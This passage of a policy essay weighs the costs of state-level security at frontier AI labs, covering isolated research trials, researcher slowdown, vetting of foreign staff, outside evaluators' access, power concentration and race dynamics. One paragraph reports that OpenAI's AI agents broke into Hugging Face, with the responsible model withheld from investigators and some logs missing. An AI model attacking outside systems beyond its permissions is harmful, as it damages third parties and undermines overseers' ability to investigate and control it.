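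Nothing on this scale has funding yet. The nearest thing is a programme for the Energy Department's laboratories to build AI models with industry. Congress provided $150 million for it through 2026, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*. That is less than 1% of what Nevo's data centres would cost, and the programme's purpose is scientific research, not protecting the labs' models.

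## What would state-level protection of model training cost, and who would bear it?

Protecting model training from the strongest states would require a lab to spend money and would slow its research. Taxpayers, foreign researchers and the outsiders who check what labs are doing would bear some of the burden. The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Anthropic has tested some of its work on isolated systems but has not published how much productivity it lost.

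### Anthropic's trial of isolated research

In February 2026 Anthropic proposed a "mock secure research environment", a very small copy of its main research systems under extreme security, to find out how much productivity its staff would lose. The environment would simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, according to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its old safety and security targets. Anthropic later added an inventory of the components it would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

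By early May, initial discussions had left the company "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the trial.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. Its engineers had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much productivity fell. They had also listed the controls isolation would require and started adding them to live systems. The company plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

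The trial probably understates the full cost because Anthropic did little work on physical security, which SL5 would require. The company may still have doubts about isolated research despite the plan to run models in isolation. A finished model can answer questions with fixed software and little outside data, whereas researchers constantly change their code and bring in new material.

Some protections already appear affordable. Anthropic, for example, began signing all its internal model traffic, which helps it check that answers come from the right weights.

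### How much would research slow down?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose RAND study covers the protection of research ideas, describe how the burden grows with each insight security level:

| Level | Burden on the lab | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Minimal | Encrypted disks, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Noticeable | No personal devices or removable storage for research, software that flags unusual behaviour by staff |
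| ISL4 | Likely to change how the lab works | No AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere, checks on people leaving secure areas, compulsory holidays |
| ISL5 | Severe | Separate suppliers for different research compartments, no exceptions even when systems fail |

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that defending against states required strong, expensive measures, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were worth that much disruption.

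*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers would lose time waiting for approval to run experiments or use new tools. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues, and might not be able to export results that reveal too much about the weights. They would also have less freedom to use the newest models in their own work, which would slow them more as AI does more of the research. The essay argues that safety research might suffer most, because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available. It still concludes that these losses are small compared with the benefit of protecting a technology that could cause extreme harm.

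These are informed opinions, not measurements, but simple arithmetic shows why the size of the slowdown matters. If security reduces a lab's pace by a fraction s, a year's work takes longer by

d = 12s / (1 − s) months

If security measures reduce a lab's pace by 10%, a year's work takes about 1.3 months longer. A 20% reduction adds three months, and 30% adds about five. Three months is roughly the gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best public American ones, so a lab could lose as much time to its own security in a year as a Chinese competitor would need to catch up.

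The SL5 Task Force has tried to limit the slowdown. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues allows AI systems to run experiments that no human has fully reviewed, if the experiments run in confined environments away from the weights. As a speculative example, it suggests that labs training one model at several sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media.

A lab could also delay the most disruptive measures until its models are valuable enough to justify them. One reply to *The Checklist*, a 2024 post by an Anthropic researcher, argues that labs need SL5 once AI makes AI research more than five times as productive. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, without a special effort, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. If a lab prepares the buildings and hardware early, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend,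 it pays for construction in advance, but its researchers don't work under the strictest rules until the lab activates them.

Dollar estimates are scarce. Nevo expected government-owned SL5 sites to cost tens of billions, but that figure covers entire data centres, not just the added security.

### Why a lab may spend too little

Nevo's point that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach can be put in numbers. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and reduces the annual chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would cost the lab $4 billion, the measure saves it an average of $400 million a year and is a bad investment. If the same theft would also do $20 billion of harm to other people, the total expected saving is $2.4 billion, and the measure is well worth its cost. (All these figures are invented.)

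Nevo also worried that a lab spending heavily on security would fall behind its rivals. A rule covering all American labs would remove most of that disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

Labs probably don't neglect security completely. A lab could lose its technical lead, its government contracts and its investors' trust after a theft. Constantin reported that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, which suggests that it takes spies seriously. Anthropic postponed its isolation trial to make more urgent fixes, which was reasonable because an isolated network is of little use if an intruder can get in through a weaker system.

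The argument that labs underinvest in security is weak for ordinary crime, because the lab is the main victim, but strong for state operations, because other people could suffer most of the harm. Outsiders can't measure the shortfall without knowing what labs spend on security and what each protection achieves.

A government could make labs pay through regulation, and they would pass some of the cost on to customers. It could also pay part of the cost itself, as Nevo proposes. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) suggested cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a certain level. Other electricity users might then pay for the cheaper power, and a data centre's neighbours might lose the protection of the building rules.

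Public money is easier to justify for things every lab can use, such as tamper-resistant chips and better methods of detecting poisoned data, than for guards at one wealthy company's offices.

### Foreign researchers

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated in other countries (cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, 2026). All 11 researchers Meta named when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (The Star, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). Immigrants also founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 US companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups (Axios, *Immigrant founders are the norm in key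 U.S. AI firms*, 2025).

Many Chinese researchers stay in the United States for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a group who had worked at American institutions six years earlier and found that 87 still did, 41 of them in companies.

These figures do not measure how many people a nationality rule would exclude from a frontier lab. Many foreign-born researchers are now American citizens, and the labs do not publish their staff's citizenship. Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B skilled-worker visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026 (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*), but that count leaves out permanent residents and holders of other visas.

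The June 2026 export order briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models. Just Security also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign staff at all American labs from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

### Nationality rules and the insider risk

Insiders pose a risk to AI labs. In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI on suspicion of planting a secret recording device (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Colleagues found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room, where it had been for about two days, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

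Prosecutors charged the Saudi OpenAI employee with intercepting conversations, not with espionage. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that the government had not said whether he acted alone or for another state. If the allegations are true, neither a ban on Chinese employees nor tighter control of model weights would have prevented the recording.

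The best argument for considering nationality is that a foreign government can put pressure on an employee's relatives at home. A broad ban on foreign nationals would still be a crude response. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, 400 of them foreign nationals, and one of the 1,000 is a spy. Even with an 80% chance that the spy is a foreign national, excluding all 400 would remove at least 399 innocent people and leave a 20% chance of missing the spy.

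A lab can't ignore nationality altogether, because of the deemed-export rules. Nationals of partner countries qualify for some exceptions to the licence requirement, but Chinese nationals have no comparable one. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. The rules for military technology are stricter and include a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals.

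Just Security proposes matching background checks to each employee's access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. For people who use unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests, the lab would also look at foreign travel, business ties and contacts. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including checks for financial problems that might make them easier to bribe.

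The SL5 draft uses a similar system with five tiers. Everyone would complete a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

Government clearances would draw on intelligence files that companies can't see, but Thiergart said in 2025 that the process was too slow for the AI industry. California law lets job applicants request copies of some reports that outside investigators prepare, which could alert a suspected spy. Under the partnerships in Memorandum 11, the government could keep such information itself and give the lab only a recommendation.

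Graded vetting is better supported than a nationality ban because it also covers spies from unexpected countries and citizens who take bribes. But it would weigh more heavily on some groups, because someone with parents in Shanghai will naturally visit and stay in touch with them. Reviewers would need to look for suspicious conduct, not just ties to China, and employees should have some way to challenge mistakes.

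### The China Initiative

An earlier US programme against Chinese economic espionage, the Justice Department's China Initiative, became associated with suspicion based on ethnicity. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was supposed to target trade-secret theft, but prosecutors also charged academics with concealing Chinese connections. They dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after his first trial ended without a verdict.

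When the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, Matthew Olsen, the department's national-security chief, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions. But he acknowledged that grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. The threat of Chinese espionage was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal American aviation secrets. Prosecutors built that case on what he had done, which is a better model for protecting AI labs than searching for people with Chinese connections.

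Even people who want to keep foreign staff can easily confuse ethnicity with citizenship. In her talk, Thiergart argued that the United States should welcome anyone who wants to work for its side and can pass suitable checks. To illustrate the industry's reliance on non-citizens, she offered an informal guess that about 70% of xAI's technical staff were East Asian, but people's ethnicity doesn't show whether they are US citizens.

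Suspicion can also drive researchers away. A New York Times article reposted by Low (2025) described Chinese researchers who avoided leaving the United States because they feared officials would not let them return. It also reported that Yao Shunyu had left Anthropic for Google, partly because of how Anthropic's executives spoke publicly about China. Yao went to another American lab, but the next researcher who leaves may go to a Chinese company, since Chinese companies now offer more work at the frontier than they did a few years ago.

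### Can outsiders still check a closed lab?

Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest tier of vetting would need a constant escort in protected areas, and the lab would log everything they did. An independent evaluator could still test a model there, but would need the lab's permission to enter and to take results out.

Publishing would also become harder. The ISL4 measures listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include publication reviews, social media rules and canary traps, in which a company plants false details to identify who leaked them. These traps can expose spies, but also employees who tell reporters about safety problems, or sources like the two who revealed OpenAI's 2023 break-in.

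Labs already withhold important information without SL5. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not give outside investigators access to the internal model largely responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). About 10% of the agents' activity logs were also missing. Members of Congress complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had not released the relevant logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Stricter security would give a lab a more respectable reason to refuse such requests.

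Besides secrecy, lack of time can be an obstacle to outside testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers say they now sometimes get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. A lab could give them more time without revealing any secrets.

The usual reply to these concerns is that labs can vet evaluators as they vet employees. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each frontier developer hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would ensure evaluators had enough money and access. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) revised in April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by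 15 December on how governments could support evaluators embedded in the labs and protect their independence.

Vetted access could preserve much of the technical scrutiny if evaluators can publish their conclusions even when they must keep the details secret. It would do little for journalists, who can't do their job if they promise to keep a lab's secrets. Employees would need a protected way to report problems to someone outside the company. RAND's framework includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, so RAND considered it compatible with security.

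Unlike an evaluator hired by the lab, a regulator could also demand evidence. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer put such limits on a crash investigation. Investigators with security clearances could examine a closed lab without exposing its weights, but they would need the legal power to enter.

### Who would control the protected models?

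Labs that depend on security services for vetting, intelligence and guarded buildings would find it harder to oppose the government. A government that decides who may work in a lab could stop its research without issuing a formal order. According to Rahman, Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list many risks that never happen, so the warning isn't evidence that the government plans such actions. But Anthropic had already gone from holding a Top Secret facility clearance to being a designated supply-chain risk.

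Expensive security also favours large companies, because a vetting department costs much the same whether a lab trains one model or five. If state-level protection cost $500 million a year, it would take 1% of a $50 billion budget but half of a $1 billion one. Smaller labs might share secure sites to save money, but whoever ran those sites would decide which labs could use them.

*Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that if several groups were close to building AI that matched human intelligence, the US government would start its own project or join forces with one company, and stop the others from advancing. The essay advises companies that want to be chosen to have very tight security ready. This is speculation, but it shows how security could become a requirement for becoming a government-backed monopoly.

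Supporters of stronger protection reply that weak security also gives power to whoever steals the model. American voters and courts have some influence over their own government and companies, but almost none over a foreign intelligence service. The essay adds that even partial protection helps, because a state that steals a model may guard its copy, while a model that many groups can steal may eventually reach terrorists.

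This is a strong argument for preventing theft but a weaker answer to the concern about concentrated power. A lab keeps its model after a thief copies it, so theft adds another powerful owner. Preventing theft does not restrain the people who control access to the model, which is another reason to give a civilian body, not the security agencies, the final say over who may use the models.

### Would better security calm a race?

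Some people think security would calm an AI race. They expect a leading lab to slow down and spend part of its lead on safety only if it trusts that rivals can't steal its work in the meantime. This assumes that rivals depend on theft to catch up and that the leader would use the time for safety.

Protection preserves a lead but also uses some of it up. Suppose a lab is six months ahead with an unreleased model and a thief would need a month to get a stolen copy working. With a 50% chance of theft, the lab's average lead is 3.5 months. Now suppose that strict security reduces the chance of theft to 10%:

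| Slowdown from a year of strict security | Lead if nobody steals the model | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| 10% | 4.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 2.8 months |

In this invented example, if the only goal is to preserve the lead, security stops being worthwhile at a slowdown of about 16%. It might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing an army from getting the model. The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't change its pace in response.

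Some people worry that tighter security would intensify an AI race. A rival that sees a lab move behind guarded fences may conclude that the lab is building a weapon and hurry to build its own. This worry assumes that the rival watches closely for such signals and might otherwise have shown restraint.

American officials' language gives this concern some support. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the arrest at OpenAI showed "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative", although prosecutors in the case had not alleged that any foreign government was involved. Officials could promote the same security measures as protection against theft and accidents, without describing AI as a race that one country has to win.

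Neither side's assumptions about rivals fully fit China. Chinese companies are only a few months behind American labs without any confirmed theft of model weights, so better security would not guarantee a long lead. But they already compete hard and face American chip controls, so added security at American labs would probably change their plans less than those controls have.

Another argument for security does not depend on having a lead. Thiergart argued in her talk that if China and the United States were level when AI began to automate AI research, each would have a strong incentive to sabotage the other, and a lab that lost even weeks might never catch up. Better defences would make such an attack less tempting, although supporters of mutual sabotage as a deterrent want the projects to remain vulnerable.

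Better security is more likely to ease an AI race than intensify it, provided that it doesn't slow research too much and that governments present it as protection. It is less certain that the leading lab would use its lead for safety, since a protected lab could just as easily use the time to get further ahead. Anthropic has said that policymakers may need to target the pace of AI development directly. It plans to publish options for doing so by 15 January 2027, or explain why it won't.
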